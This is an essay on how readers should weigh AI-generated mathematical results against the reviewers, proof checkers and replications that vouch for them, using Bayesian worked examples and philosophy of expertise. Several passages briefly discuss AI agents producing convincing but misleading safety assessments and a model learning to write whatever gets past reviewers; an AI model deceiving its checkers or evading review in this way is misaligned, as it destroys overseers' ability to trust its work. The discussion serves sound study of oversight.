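# Trust in AI-generated research and trust in those who check it

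## What an AI research announcement asks a reader to believe

AI-generated research is mathematical or scientific work whose central result comes from an artificial intelligence system, now usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. The best-known cases are in mathematics. Between October 2025 and December 2026, such systems solved, or helped solve, problems that had been open for decades.

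Very few people can check a research proof like this, because it draws on definitions and earlier theorems that only specialists know. Even mathematicians from a neighbouring field may be unable to tell whether it is correct. Readers who can't check a proof rely on what they read about the AI that produced it and about the people or programs that checked it. Belief based on a reader's opinion of the AI is trust in the system, and belief based on their opinion of the checkers is trust in the check.

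### Four claims in one package

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, is a typical AI research announcement. It presented ten results, each settling or making substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. An unreleased model found the arguments, using about $2,000 of computing at list prices. People then wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI accepted responsibility for correctness and named no outside reviewer.

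A reader who accepts an AI research announcement in full believes at least four things: that the results are true, that they are new, that the AI did the work, and that someone or something competent checked them. Any one of these can be false even if the other three are true.

Whether an announced result is true depends on which statement is meant. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, reviewed 18 assessments of the ten results and found no confirmed error remaining in any main theorem. They also distinguished three things that readers tend to confuse: the proposition the computer checked, the theorem printed in the manuscript, and the achievement described in the publicity. Any two of these can differ. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of water and air, can break down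 when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, point out that most people use "the Navier–Stokes problem" to mean the version without such a force. A reader who concluded from the headline that this version was settled would be mistaken, even if the proof is correct.

Nobody can tell whether a result is new by studying its proof alone, because newness depends on what others have already done. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a semi-automatic screening of 700 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which flagged 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 that received grades, 63 were correct and 13 meaningful, and most turned out to be rediscoveries. In a milder case, reviewers examined one of OpenAI's ten results, a lower bound on the work needed to compute a quantity called the permanent. They thought the proof very likely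 right but wanted the credit stated more carefully, because its general tools were already well established.

The claim that "the AI did it" can describe very different kinds of involvement. *From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) discusses recent results in information theory in which a model suggested a proof, held a long mathematical conversation with a researcher, or served as one part of a larger search program. The phrase "AI-discovered mathematics" covers all three. Tian and Narayanan propose asking separately how AI took part in formulating the problem, solving it, verifying the solution and writing it up. The distinction already mattered in February 2026, when OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level questions from First Proof, a challenge whose rules exclude human mathematical input. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents the attempts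 as a test of what AI can prove, but human experts had given feedback during the work, so it is hard to say how much of any success was due to the model.

The number of failures also matters. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Tao (2026) complains that companies announce successes, keep quiet about failures, and often don't disclose the number of attempts. A reader may therefore be unable to tell from a press release whether a model solves nine problems in ten or one in a thousand.

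Finally, readers may assume that someone has checked the results. Tao reports that websites collecting open problems hold dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct, and that no expert has volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them. In several cases, the people who submitted the proofs said they were not qualified to judge them. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, complains in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that people treated the problems in OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 manuscripts as solved on the day it appeared, well before mathematicians had a chance to verify the solutions.

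### One proof, announced three ways

Suppose a company's model produces a forty-page proof of a conjecture about colouring maps on a doughnut-shaped surface. (The conjecture, people and numbers are invented.) Two outside specialists review it before release. Hartley, who works on colouring problems, goes through pages 1 to 28 line by line. Novak reruns the computer search on pages 29 to 36, and neither of them reads the four-page appendix.

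Suppose a company's press office has three drafts of an announcement. The first says, "Our model solved the doughnut colouring conjecture." The second says, "Experts confirmed our model's proof of the doughnut colouring conjecture." The third names the experts, Hartley and Novak, lists the pages each read, and says that nobody outside the company has read the appendix.

A reader's *credence* is how strongly they believe a claim, given as a probability from 0 to 1. A schoolteacher who follows science news might have a credence of 0.6 after reading the first draft, 0.8 after the second and 0.9 after the third. The proof and the checking are the same for all three drafts. Only the *framing* differs, meaning the company's choice of wording, order, numbers and omissions in presenting the result.

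The teacher is being reasonable, though. The first draft would read the same if nobody had looked at the proof. The "experts" in the second could be two outsiders who spent a month on the proof or five employees who skimmed it. She learns from the third draft where there could still be an error, and she could write to Hartley and ask about it.

Hartley and Novak are *verifiers*, meaning people, groups or programs that examine a result and could have rejected it. A copy editor who polished all forty pages isn't a verifier, because they could not have rejected the theorem as false. Hartley and Novak are also *named reviewers*, because the third draft identifies them publicly and they state what they checked.

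One announcement isn't enough to judge the teacher's numbers, because a credence of 0.8 is compatible with the proof being either right or wrong. Suppose she gave 0.8 to a hundred announcements. If about eighty hold up, her *calibration*, the match between how confident she is and how often she is right, is good at that level. If fifty hold up, she was too trusting, and if all hundred do, she was too doubtful.

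### What the usual checks catch and miss

The simplest check is for an expert to read the argument. A good reader can find a false step, a missing condition, a result that someone had already proved, or a title that claims more than the theorem proves. The value of this check depends on how closely the expert reads. One reviewer of OpenAI's ten results recalculated a central constant and found the argument consistent, but did not claim to have rederived every estimate behind it. Sienicki and Sienicki consider such candour part of what makes a report useful, because a reviewer who finds no error has not necessarily verified the whole proof.

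Expert readers also raise false alarms. An early audit of another of the ten results reported an apparently serious mistake. The software that extracted the text had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failing into the probability of succeeding, and the auditors withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page. Sometimes experts cannot verify a proof at all. Referees worked for years on the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and could not certify it.

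In journal peer review, an editor picks two or three experts, usually anonymous to the author, to advise on whether the work is correct, new and important enough to print. It helps that the reviewers have less stake in the result than the author, but they miss a lot. In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira collect, reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had planted in a manuscript, and training barely helped.

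Those trials count flaws within a manuscript, so they don't quite measure the *false pass rate* of peer review, the share of wrong results that a check lets through. A reviewer who spots one fatal flaw out of four may still stop the paper. Few comparable measurements exist for mathematics, but there are cautionary cases. The generalized quantum Stein's lemma, a much-used theorem in quantum information, appeared in print in 2010, and nobody found the gap in its proof for thirteen years. Peer review is also slow. A 2013 study put the average time from submission to publication at nine to eighteen months, depending on the field, so a reader who sees an AI result on the day it is announced will rarely have a journal's decision to rely on.

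*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, this takes so many steps that a computer has to do it. Most recent AI mathematics uses the proof assistant Lean, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. A person or an AI writes the definitions, theorem and proof as code, and a small core program called the *kernel* accepts or rejects each step. Authors can build on a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that have already passed this check.

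Barring a fault in the kernel, an invalid step does not get through, however plausible it looks. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) accordingly ranks formal proof at the top of a "trust spectrum", above symbolic checking by computer algebra programs, with numerical spot checks at the bottom. But the kernel has no way of telling whether the theorem in the code is the one its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the program, has a two-line example. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers: for any exponent $n \geq 3$, no such $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy

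$$a^n + b^n = c^n.$$

The post's code looks like that statement, and Lean accepts it as a well-formed claim. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the claim in the code is false.

The proof checker would expose that error, because it will not pass a proof of a false statement. Errors that make a statement trivially true are harder to catch. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a formal proof in the theory of gases where one class of objects contained only the zero function. Lean accepted the proof, and a human reviewer noticed the problem. Passing the check also doesn't settle an announcement's other claims. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in formal mathematics, stress that even a faithful and correct formal proof leaves open whether the result is new and how its authors obtained it.

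Tao describes a formally verified proof as one whose correctness no longer rests on its author's reputation or diligence. Friedman accepts results that Lean has verified but calls his acceptance basically an appeal to authority, because he hasn't studied the proofs and convinced himself. These views are more compatible than they seem, because the reader no longer relies on the author but does rely on the kernel and on whoever compared the code with the printed theorem.

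The remaining check is replication, which means someone else repeating the work. For a computation, they rerun the code, and for an experiment, they repeat it on new samples or new people. The closest equivalent in mathematics is a second derivation, and two proofs that use different methods are unlikely to share a mistake. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that certain points where a particular function equals zero all lie on one line. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company behind Claude, reported that its model had proved that more than 66% of them do, up from about 42%, and an independent proof by a different method later reached the same figure.

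A replication supports only what it repeats. One of OpenAI's ten results gave an infinite family of counterexamples to the mathematician Alain Connes's conjecture that certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them. Another researcher independently found a pair. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that the pair is enough to disprove the conjecture but doesn't reproduce the stronger theorem about the family. In experimental work, repetition exposes flukes and many laboratory errors, but two teams that use the same faulty instrument will agree. When teams disagree, it may take a third study to find out why.

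### Why an experiment has no formal proof

Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, uses the definition of a formal proof that the mathematician David Hilbert gave about a century ago: a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Anyone with the list can check it without knowing who wrote it, or when, or how. In the natural sciences, Nesterov notes, truth depends on believing that somebody did an experiment correctly. He adds that the contrast is less sharp in practice, because to his knowledge mathematicians have never submitted articles with proofs in Hilbert's strict form. The proof assistant Lean has made such proofs practical for some mathematicians, but nothing comparable has happened for experiments.

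Software alone can't establish an empirical conclusion. Researchers have written theories of how gases stick to surfaces in the proof assistant Lean, with every assumption explicit. Lean's kernel can confirm that the equations follow from those assumptions, but only laboratory work can show whether the gas in a particular flask meets them. A program that reads a spreadsheet of measurements can check the arithmetic and flag suspicious patterns, but it can't establish that nobody swapped two labels or left out a week of bad results. Even if the records are flawless, a trial includes only some patients, and no rule of logic can guarantee that its conclusion holds for all of them.

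Empirical fields rely on replication, which is slow and can only make a result more or less credible. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, large replication projects reproduced 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics. These figures are for human research, and they are the usual background to an AI system's announcement of a new material or drug target. In mathematics, by contrast, a check can come close to settling whether a stated theorem is true within days of the proof.

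An unreliable producer and a strict check can therefore yield announcements that are nearly always right. The claim under examination is that the way these announcements are presented can lead readers to credit the system for reliability that came from the checking. In the invented case, a reader of "Our model solved the doughnut colouring conjecture" never hears of Hartley and Novak, so if the theorem stands, she has only the model to credit.

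## Trusting the system and trusting the check

David Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), described how a mathematician comes to believe a new proof. The rules of mathematics are certain, but people make mistakes in applying them, so at first he regards his result as merely probable. His confidence grows each time he goes over the proof, grows more when his friends approve, and is highest when the whole learned world agrees. The proof doesn't change, but more people have had a chance to find a mistake in it.

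Hume's merchants resemble the readers of AI announcements even more closely. With long accounts, they seldom rely on the accountant's skill and experience alone. They set the accounts out in a way that exposes errors, which makes a correct result more probable than skill alone would. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, two totals have to match. Trusting the accountant is like trusting the AI system, and the matching totals serve as the check.

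The mathematician can still reread his proof, and the merchant can add up the columns. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, considers people who can do neither. In his account, a layperson, B, has good reasons to believe that an expert, A, has good reasons to believe some claim. B's reasons are about A, and B's learning that A has evidence doesn't strengthen the case for the claim. A chain of people relying on each other has to end with somebody who has the evidence. When the schoolteacher in the doughnut example reads the third draft, her chain ends with Hartley and Novak. When she reads "Our model solved the doughnut colouring conjecture", it leads to a press office, and she can't tell whether it goes further.

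### The argument, premise by premise

The case for putting most of the weight on the check has four premises:

1. A reader who cannot check a result believes it on someone's word.
2. That word is worth as much as its giver's reliability on this particular claim.
3. A system that produces convincing text can be convincing when it is wrong.
4. A check that could have failed adds evidence that fluent text does not.

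If all four hold, the reader should believe strongly in a proof that passed a strict check and weakly in one that passed a lax check, even if the same system wrote both equally well.

The premise about taking someone's word applies only to readers who can't check the claim themselves. If a model's output says that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can confirm it by hand. Research results are rarely so easy to check. Hardwig believes in relativity, though he admits that he struggled unsuccessfully with first-year calculus and may never be able to follow the evidence. He considers such beliefs rational, because otherwise people would become less rational as their culture learned more.

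Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, who examined more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors couldn't have explained how the team arrived at a given number. The grounds for such trust can also be personal. *The four color theorem* (2009), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, discusses the theorem that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring regions must differ. The writer tends to believe the original proof by Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, but not from first-hand knowledge. He admires Haken for refusing full credit ("Someone like that deserves to be right"), and he knows Appel's son.

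Modesty is weak evidence about a particular proof. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, uses an example to distinguish general reliability from reliability on a particular claim. A driver sits in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The speaker may be honest and have perfect eyesight, but he hasn't seen the traffic. Novak, who reran the computer search in the doughnut proof, is in a similar position with Hartley's pages.

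Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts:

- the arguments the experts give
- agreement from other experts
- other experts' appraisals of them, including credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Interests are often the easiest to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of cancer drug research, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap could come from companies choosing to study their more promising drugs, but it is large enough to make a reader careful when a company announces that its own model has proved a theorem. Hardwig observes that bias matters more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the argument themselves.

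A novice may still do this badly. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) agrees with Goldman that it is hopeless for novices to settle the disputed issue themselves, but doubts that assessing the experts will reliably lead them to a better justified judgement. This makes the second premise hard for readers to apply, but it doesn't make it false, since an unreliable person's word is worth little whether or not anyone can tell that the person is unreliable.

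Convincing mistakes are much older than AI. In 1879 the barrister Alfred Kempe published a flawed proof of the four-colour theorem that, according to Quanta Magazine, was convincing and passed as correct for over a decade. Some of its ideas were used in the eventual proof. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers can make skilled debaters and coached witnesses seem better informed than they are.

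In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues consider a plan to hand AI safety research to AI agents. They argue that the agents could produce compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments without intending to deceive, because much of the work has no clear criteria and people judge it badly. Their argument is about what could happen, and mathematics has clearer criteria. But most of the graded candidates in the Erdős screening were wrong, although each had looked promising enough to be flagged.

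The premise is sometimes too strong, because detailed text can be good evidence when it is hard to fake. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith imagines a police investigator who believes Bob's long, consistent alibi partly because she doubts that he could have invented it. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could have, so the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a coherent forty-page proof from a stranger used to show at least that the author had years of training. It shows less when a model can write forty coherent pages about a false theorem as easily as about a true one.

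### The reviewer who approves everything

A check adds evidence only if it was more likely to pass a correct result than a wrong one. Goldman gives this condition for a second expert who agrees with a first. Applied to a reviewer, with $H$ standing for "the proof is correct", it becomes

$$P(\text{approval} \mid \text{author's claim}, H) > P(\text{approval} \mid \text{author's claim}, \text{not } H).$$

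A reviewer who is as likely to approve a claim when it is false as when it is true is what Goldman calls a "non-discriminating reflector", and their approval adds no evidence beyond the author's own claim.

Suppose a reviewer called Ames approves every proof she is sent. If a company sends her fifty proofs and forty are right, 80% of her approvals are correct. But a reader who was 80% confident in each proof before hearing from Ames should still be 80% confident afterwards. If the company's next model gets 49 proofs out of 50 right, 98% of her approvals will be correct, although she hasn't changed how she reviews. A reviewer who approved four proofs in five at random would be just as uninformative. To tell Ames from a good reviewer, the reader needs to know what she does with wrong proofs, which a list of the theorems she has approved can't show.

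The same condition applies to fluent writing. If a model writes false proofs as smoothly as true ones, its smooth proofs are no more likely to be correct than its clumsy ones. If its false proofs tend to be vaguer, smoothness is some evidence that a proof is correct. The fourth premise is therefore a claim about degree. Reading a proof carefully is usually a much better way to tell whether it is correct than judging its prose style.

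Goldman originally made the point about gurus. If followers believe whatever their guru believes, a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that experts who aren't independent can sometimes add to each other's evidence, and that Goldman's formal argument to the contrary depends on an illegitimate assumption. He has a point, because followers may have chosen their guru well, and then the size of the following is some evidence for an outsider. But Ames doesn't choose anything, and the argument for following the check needs only her case, where approval is equally likely whether the proof is right or wrong.

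### An oracle that nobody has checked

In the opposite case, a machine prints only true mathematical statements, but nobody has ever checked one. A second machine looks just like it, but half of what it prints is false. A reader who believed everything the first machine printed would never be wrong. But she can't tell which machine she has, and she would have the same reasons for believing the second.

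Some philosophers would say she is justified anyway. Under process reliabilism, a theory Goldman developed, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer doesn't know the process is reliable. In *Experts*, however, Goldman considers only the reasons a hearer has, because a novice choosing between two speakers can't appeal to anything hidden in the speakers' minds. A reader deciding what to make of an announcement is in the same situation.

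If mathematicians then check three hundred of the first machine's statements and all of them hold, she has good reason to believe the next one before anyone checks it. Her trust in the system would then rest on those earlier checks.

Thomas Tymoczko considered a harder version in 1979. He imagined a supercomputer producing a proof that ordinary arithmetic contradicts itself, one so long and complex that no mathematician could understand it except in the most general terms. He asked whether anyone could have enough faith in computers to accept the result. He was writing about the four-colour theorem, which Appel and Haken had proved in 1976 with a program that worked through almost two thousand map configurations. In his view, a proof has to be convincing, expressible in purely logical steps, and *surveyable*, meaning that human mathematicians can go through it. The Appel–Haken proof was not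 surveyable. He argued that it had a gap, which Appel and Haken had filled with the result of a well-designed experiment, and that calling it a proof changed the meaning of the word.

The philosopher Paul Teller replied that surveyability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. Nobody rejects a proof because students can't follow it, so mathematicians shouldn't reject one just because they struggle with it. Philosophers were still discussing whether to call the computer's part a proof or an experiment in 2017. Secco and Pereira (2017) argued that handling this distinction properly removes some of the supposed problems.

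Meanwhile, mathematicians had found a practical answer. Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*, describes a version of the four-colour proof that a proof assistant has checked, including the computation. Readers no longer had to trust a special-purpose program from the 1970s, because they could rely on a small general-purpose checker that other people had examined and used for other theorems. The proof was still no shorter or easier to survey, and checking it this way doesn't settle whether anyone understands the theorem.

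### Calculators, and checking the checkers

The obvious objection to this is that people reasonably trust a pocket calculator's answer to a long division without asking who reviewed it. If a long record of right answers can earn direct trust for a calculator, it could presumably do the same for an AI mathematician. *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science* (2025) describes this way of justifying the use of systems that nobody fully understands. Researchers infer reliability from past performance, without explaining why the system succeeds. The philosopher Eamon Duede calls this "brute inductivism".

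Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, provided the novice can judge them. His example is an eclipse predicted for Santa Fe in April 2130. Only specialists can say today whether the prediction is right, but on the day itself anyone there can see whether the eclipse happens. Novices can check chess programs in the same way. Nesterov notes that nobody can look at a neural network's numbers and extract the insight it uses to beat a grandmaster, but anyone who knows the rules can see that it won.

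So the objection is right in principle. A good enough record justifies trusting a system directly, and the record is good because people could check the individual answers. But the public can't see whether a research theorem is true the way they can see whether a predicted eclipse happens. Somebody competent has to examine the proof before it can count as a success or a failure. Companies often withhold the failures, as Tao complains, and they replace their models every few months, so the record may belong to an earlier system.

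Even an honest record may come from easier problems. In Carlsmith's example, people can evaluate physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2, and success there is some evidence about how it would do on level 3. Trusting a calculator requires little extrapolation, because the next long division is much like the last. But a conjecture that specialists have failed to settle for forty years may be very unlike the problems a model has already solved.

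Another objection is that checkers make mistakes too, so somebody has to check them, and somebody else has to check those people. Hume argued that anyone who judges a claim to be probable should allow for the weakness of their own judgement, then for error in that allowance, and so on forever. He thought each new doubt must weaken the belief, until none remained. But he didn't expect anyone to lose all belief, because human nature makes people go on judging, and the later doubts are so strained that they have little influence.

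In *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, Millican mentions what used to be the standard reply, that further reflection need not lower the probability. Suppose a reader gives a proof a 0.9 probability of being correct, then realises that her estimate might be off by 0.05 in either direction. If both directions are equally likely, her best estimate is still 0.9. Millican's own, more basic objection is that reason doesn't oblige anyone to begin the endless series of reassessments.

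That answers the sceptic, but it doesn't make any particular checker good. Hardwig points out that a patient who asks other doctors about a cardiologist still relies on experts and has "only extended and refined this reliance". This still helps if the doctors can recognise a bad cardiologist. Goldman adds that the chain of reliance can end in something a layperson can observe, such as an engineer's repairs working or a rocket reaching the moon. Experts who have proved themselves this way can train and vouch for others.

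A checker may also be an AI, and companies have an obvious reason to use one, since it is cheap and can work without rest. The four premises don't require a human checker. An AI reviewer that rejected 95 of 100 wrong proofs would be a better check than a professor who rejected 60. But the reviewer may be too similar to the author. If a model wrote a false lemma because it rated the lemma as plausible, a second copy of the model may approve it for the same reason, and then the company has built an expensive version of Ames. Lean's kernel is also a program, but it doesn't rely on the author's judgment of what is plausible.

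AI can also help human checkers, for example by breaking a long task into small pieces or by arguing both sides of a question for a human judge. Carlsmith is unsure how much these methods can help. He doubts that a large team of average online gig workers could evaluate new research in string theory, a highly mathematical part of physics, even if every task were split up and AIs debated the relevant points.

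### Whether depending on AI is different in kind

Philosophers disagree about whether relying on an AI is a case of relying on an expert. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) argues that it isn't. Koskinen distinguishes trust from reliance. People who rely on a rope or a thermometer can be disappointed, but only someone who is responsible for their actions can betray them. Scientists need trust, not just reliance, because they can't recheck everything their colleagues do. Koskinen quotes a 1991 paper in which Hardwig calls the trustworthiness of members of the scientific community "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge."

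This account covers instruments as long as somebody understands them. A biologist who can't explain her microscope trusts the people who designed it. According to Koskinen, many AI systems don't fit the account, because their computation is too fast and complex for any human to grasp, including the developers. One of her examples is a small printed patch that makes image classifiers report a toaster, almost regardless of what else is in the picture. Its inventors had a theory about why it works, but the reason isn't entirely clear. With such a system, there is nobody who understands the whole process and can take full responsibility for it.

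*Of opaque oracles* answers with the case of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Relying on such a system requires that trustworthy people have tested it and found it reliable, but not that anyone understands everything the network learned. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, objects that Koskinen's standard would also disqualify human scientists, because nobody has a full account of the mental processes behind a colleague's conclusion. Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, the technique behind these systems, but argues that their grounds for doing so are new to philosophy.

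*Of opaque oracles* has the stronger argument about whether to believe a result. Like Koskinen, it relies on accountable people, but it asks them to answer for testing the result rather than for the machine's inner workings. If Hartley says she read 28 pages and didn't, she has betrayed the schoolteacher's trust, and colleagues can hold her to account. Koskinen's worry is more serious when a system gives an answer without any steps. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) calls such answers fragile and says that at the research frontier somebody very skilled has to check them. A written proof is easier to check than a bare prediction, because a mathematician can examine each step without knowing how the model produced it.

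### Judging the output or the process

Carlsmith instead divides evaluation into *output-focused* evaluation, which examines the thing produced, and *process-focused* evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. Someone checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate could read it and try to understand its claims. Or they could consider the reputation of the professors who wrote it and the peer review it went through, both of which Carlsmith counts as process.

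For a reader who can't follow a proof, then, nearly all the evidence is about process, whether it concerns the model's reputation or Hartley's report. But Hartley evaluated the proof itself, so trusting her check means relying on a judgement of that proof, rather than on an expectation based on other proofs, as trusting the system does.

Carlsmith also thinks that real evaluations usually mix the two, and his example of an employee's code shows why a reader can't ignore the system altogether. A manager's review may be good enough to catch innocent mistakes but not deliberately hidden bugs. The review is still useful if the manager has other reasons to think the employee isn't hiding any. Similarly, a reviewer who catches honest human errors may not catch the errors of a model that has learned to write whatever gets past reviewers. Lean's kernel is much less vulnerable to this problem than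 the people who compare the Lean code with the printed theorem.

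## How far a check should raise belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, keeps trust in the system separate from trust in the check. When the evidence is that a result passed a check, the rule is

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{\text{pass rate for correct results}}{\text{false pass rate}}$$

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.2 means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The prior odds are the reader's odds before she hears about the check, and the posterior odds are her odds afterwards. Trust in the system belongs in the prior odds, and trust in the check belongs in the fraction. For a reviewer like Ames, who approves everything, both rates are 100%, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change.

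Suppose a model's proofs are right one time in five, so the schoolteacher starts with a credence of 20%. (The numbers in this and the later calculations are invented.) A reviewer passes 95% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 proofs, that means 19 of the 20 correct ones and 16 of the 80 wrong ones. Only 19 of the 35 approved proofs are correct, so an approval should raise the teacher's credence to 54%. If the reviewer instead passed only 1% of wrong proofs, fewer than one of the 80 would get through on average, and an approval should raise her credence to 96%.

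The false pass rate matters much more than the pass rate for correct results. If the first reviewer passed every correct proof instead of 95% of them, the teacher's confidence in a passed proof would rise only from 54% to 56%. A reviewer who rejected half of all correct proofs but passed only 1% of wrong ones would bring it to 93%.

The same checks have these effects on readers who start elsewhere:

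| Credence before the check | One reviewer, 20% false pass rate | Two such reviewers, independent | One strict check, 1% false pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 54% | 83% |
| 20% | 54% | 85% | 96% |
| 50% | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| 90% | 98% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

Suppose a sceptic thinks an AI-generated result has a 5% chance of being correct, and an enthusiast thinks it has a 50% chance. After the result passes one ordinary review, they are still far apart, at 20% and 83%. After it passes the strict check, they are at 83% and 99%. People who disagree about how good the AI is can still mostly agree about the result if the check is strict enough.

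### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer of the weaker kind, working independently, would pass about 18 of the 19 correct proofs that got past the first and only about 3 of the 16 wrong ones, so two approvals raise the teacher's confidence in a proof to 85%. But if the second reviewer misses the same errors as the first, all 16 wrong proofs pass again and her confidence stays at 54%. Most pairs of reviewers are somewhere in between. If the second passes 60% of the wrong proofs that fooled the first, two approvals should raise her confidence to 65%.

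Independent reviewers can still agree most of the time, since they are checking the same proof and it is either right or wrong. Their independence depends on whether they make the same mistakes. According to Goldman, a second expert can add to the first expert's judgment by reaching the conclusion by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or by going through the first expert's reasons and looking for objections that the first never considered.

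It would be wrong to combine Hartley's and Novak's approvals this way, even though they work separately, because they read different pages. Novak could not have caught a mistake on page 12. The doughnut proof is correct only if every part is, so if the teacher treats the parts as independent, she should multiply her credences in them. If she is 95% sure of Hartley's pages, 95% sure of Novak's and 90% sure of the appendix, she should be about 81% sure of the whole proof.

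Announcements rarely explain how reviewers reached their opinions, so readers have to assume something about whether those opinions are independent. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may treat experts as independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed because people in the same field are often influenced by the same third person or group, even if they never influence each other. I think Goldman's answer suits company announcements better, because one company chose all the reviewers and may have sent them the same summary. The philosopher Zach Barnett proposes asking whether, before the experts gave their opinions, one should have expected them to agree. If anyone could have predicted with certainty that twenty people would agree, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than one person's.

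This is a problem for companies that use several AI models as reviewers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Guessing at random among three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern on other tests, with greater overlap between more accurate models. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

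Most of these tests had a fixed list of answers, so the percentages may not apply to finding mistakes in proofs. But mathematicians who use the models have noticed something similar. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models and asking them what is wrong with it. He doesn't count their agreement as independent confirmation, but their objections often save him time. Even an unreliable model's objection is useful, because he can check the step in question himself.

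### Doubting that the check was real

So far the teacher has known that the check was real. Suppose she now thinks there is a 10% chance that the strict check was a formality that passes everything. A wrong proof then has a 10.9% chance of passing, because it passes 1% of the time if the check was real and always if it wasn't. After an approval, her credence that the proof is correct is 69% instead of 96%.

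Making the check stricter would hardly help her. Even if a real check never passed a wrong proof, her confidence in the proof would reach only 70%. Halving her doubt about whether the check was real would raise her confidence to 80%, and reducing that doubt to 1% would raise it to 92%.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes a similar argument about scientific risk estimates. A report might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, using an argument that looks solid but has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand when the argument is flawed, the overall chance is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. An announcement that quotes a tiny error rate for its checking software has the same weakness, because the chance that somebody ran the software on the wrong file is much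 higher.

Several weaker checks can be better than one strong check when their reliability is in doubt. Suppose the teacher hears from two of the weaker reviewers and has a separate 10% doubt about each. Their approvals raise her belief to 74%, which is higher than the strict check raised it with the same doubt. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic work, compares one very strong piece of evidence with ten weaker, independent pieces that would together count for as much if all were reliable. Doubt about reliability weakens the ten pieces much less than the single one.

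Further agreement between checks should keep raising belief only if the checks don't share a source of error. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models a police identity parade in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. The model includes a 1% chance that the police ran the parade so badly that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree, and it starts to fall after the first few. Witnesses make mistakes, so if thirteen all pick the same person, something was probably wrong with the parade.

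Reviewers make fewer mistakes than eyewitnesses, but their unanimous agreement can also become less convincing as their number grows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company showed all its reviewers a summary and asked them to sign it. Four approvals from the weaker kind of reviewer would raise the teacher's confidence in the proof to 67%, but twenty would raise it to only 51%. If twenty reviewers actually checked a correct proof, and each rejects one correct proof in twenty, they would all approve it only 36% of the time. Twenty approvals should therefore make her suspect that the reviewers just signed the summary.

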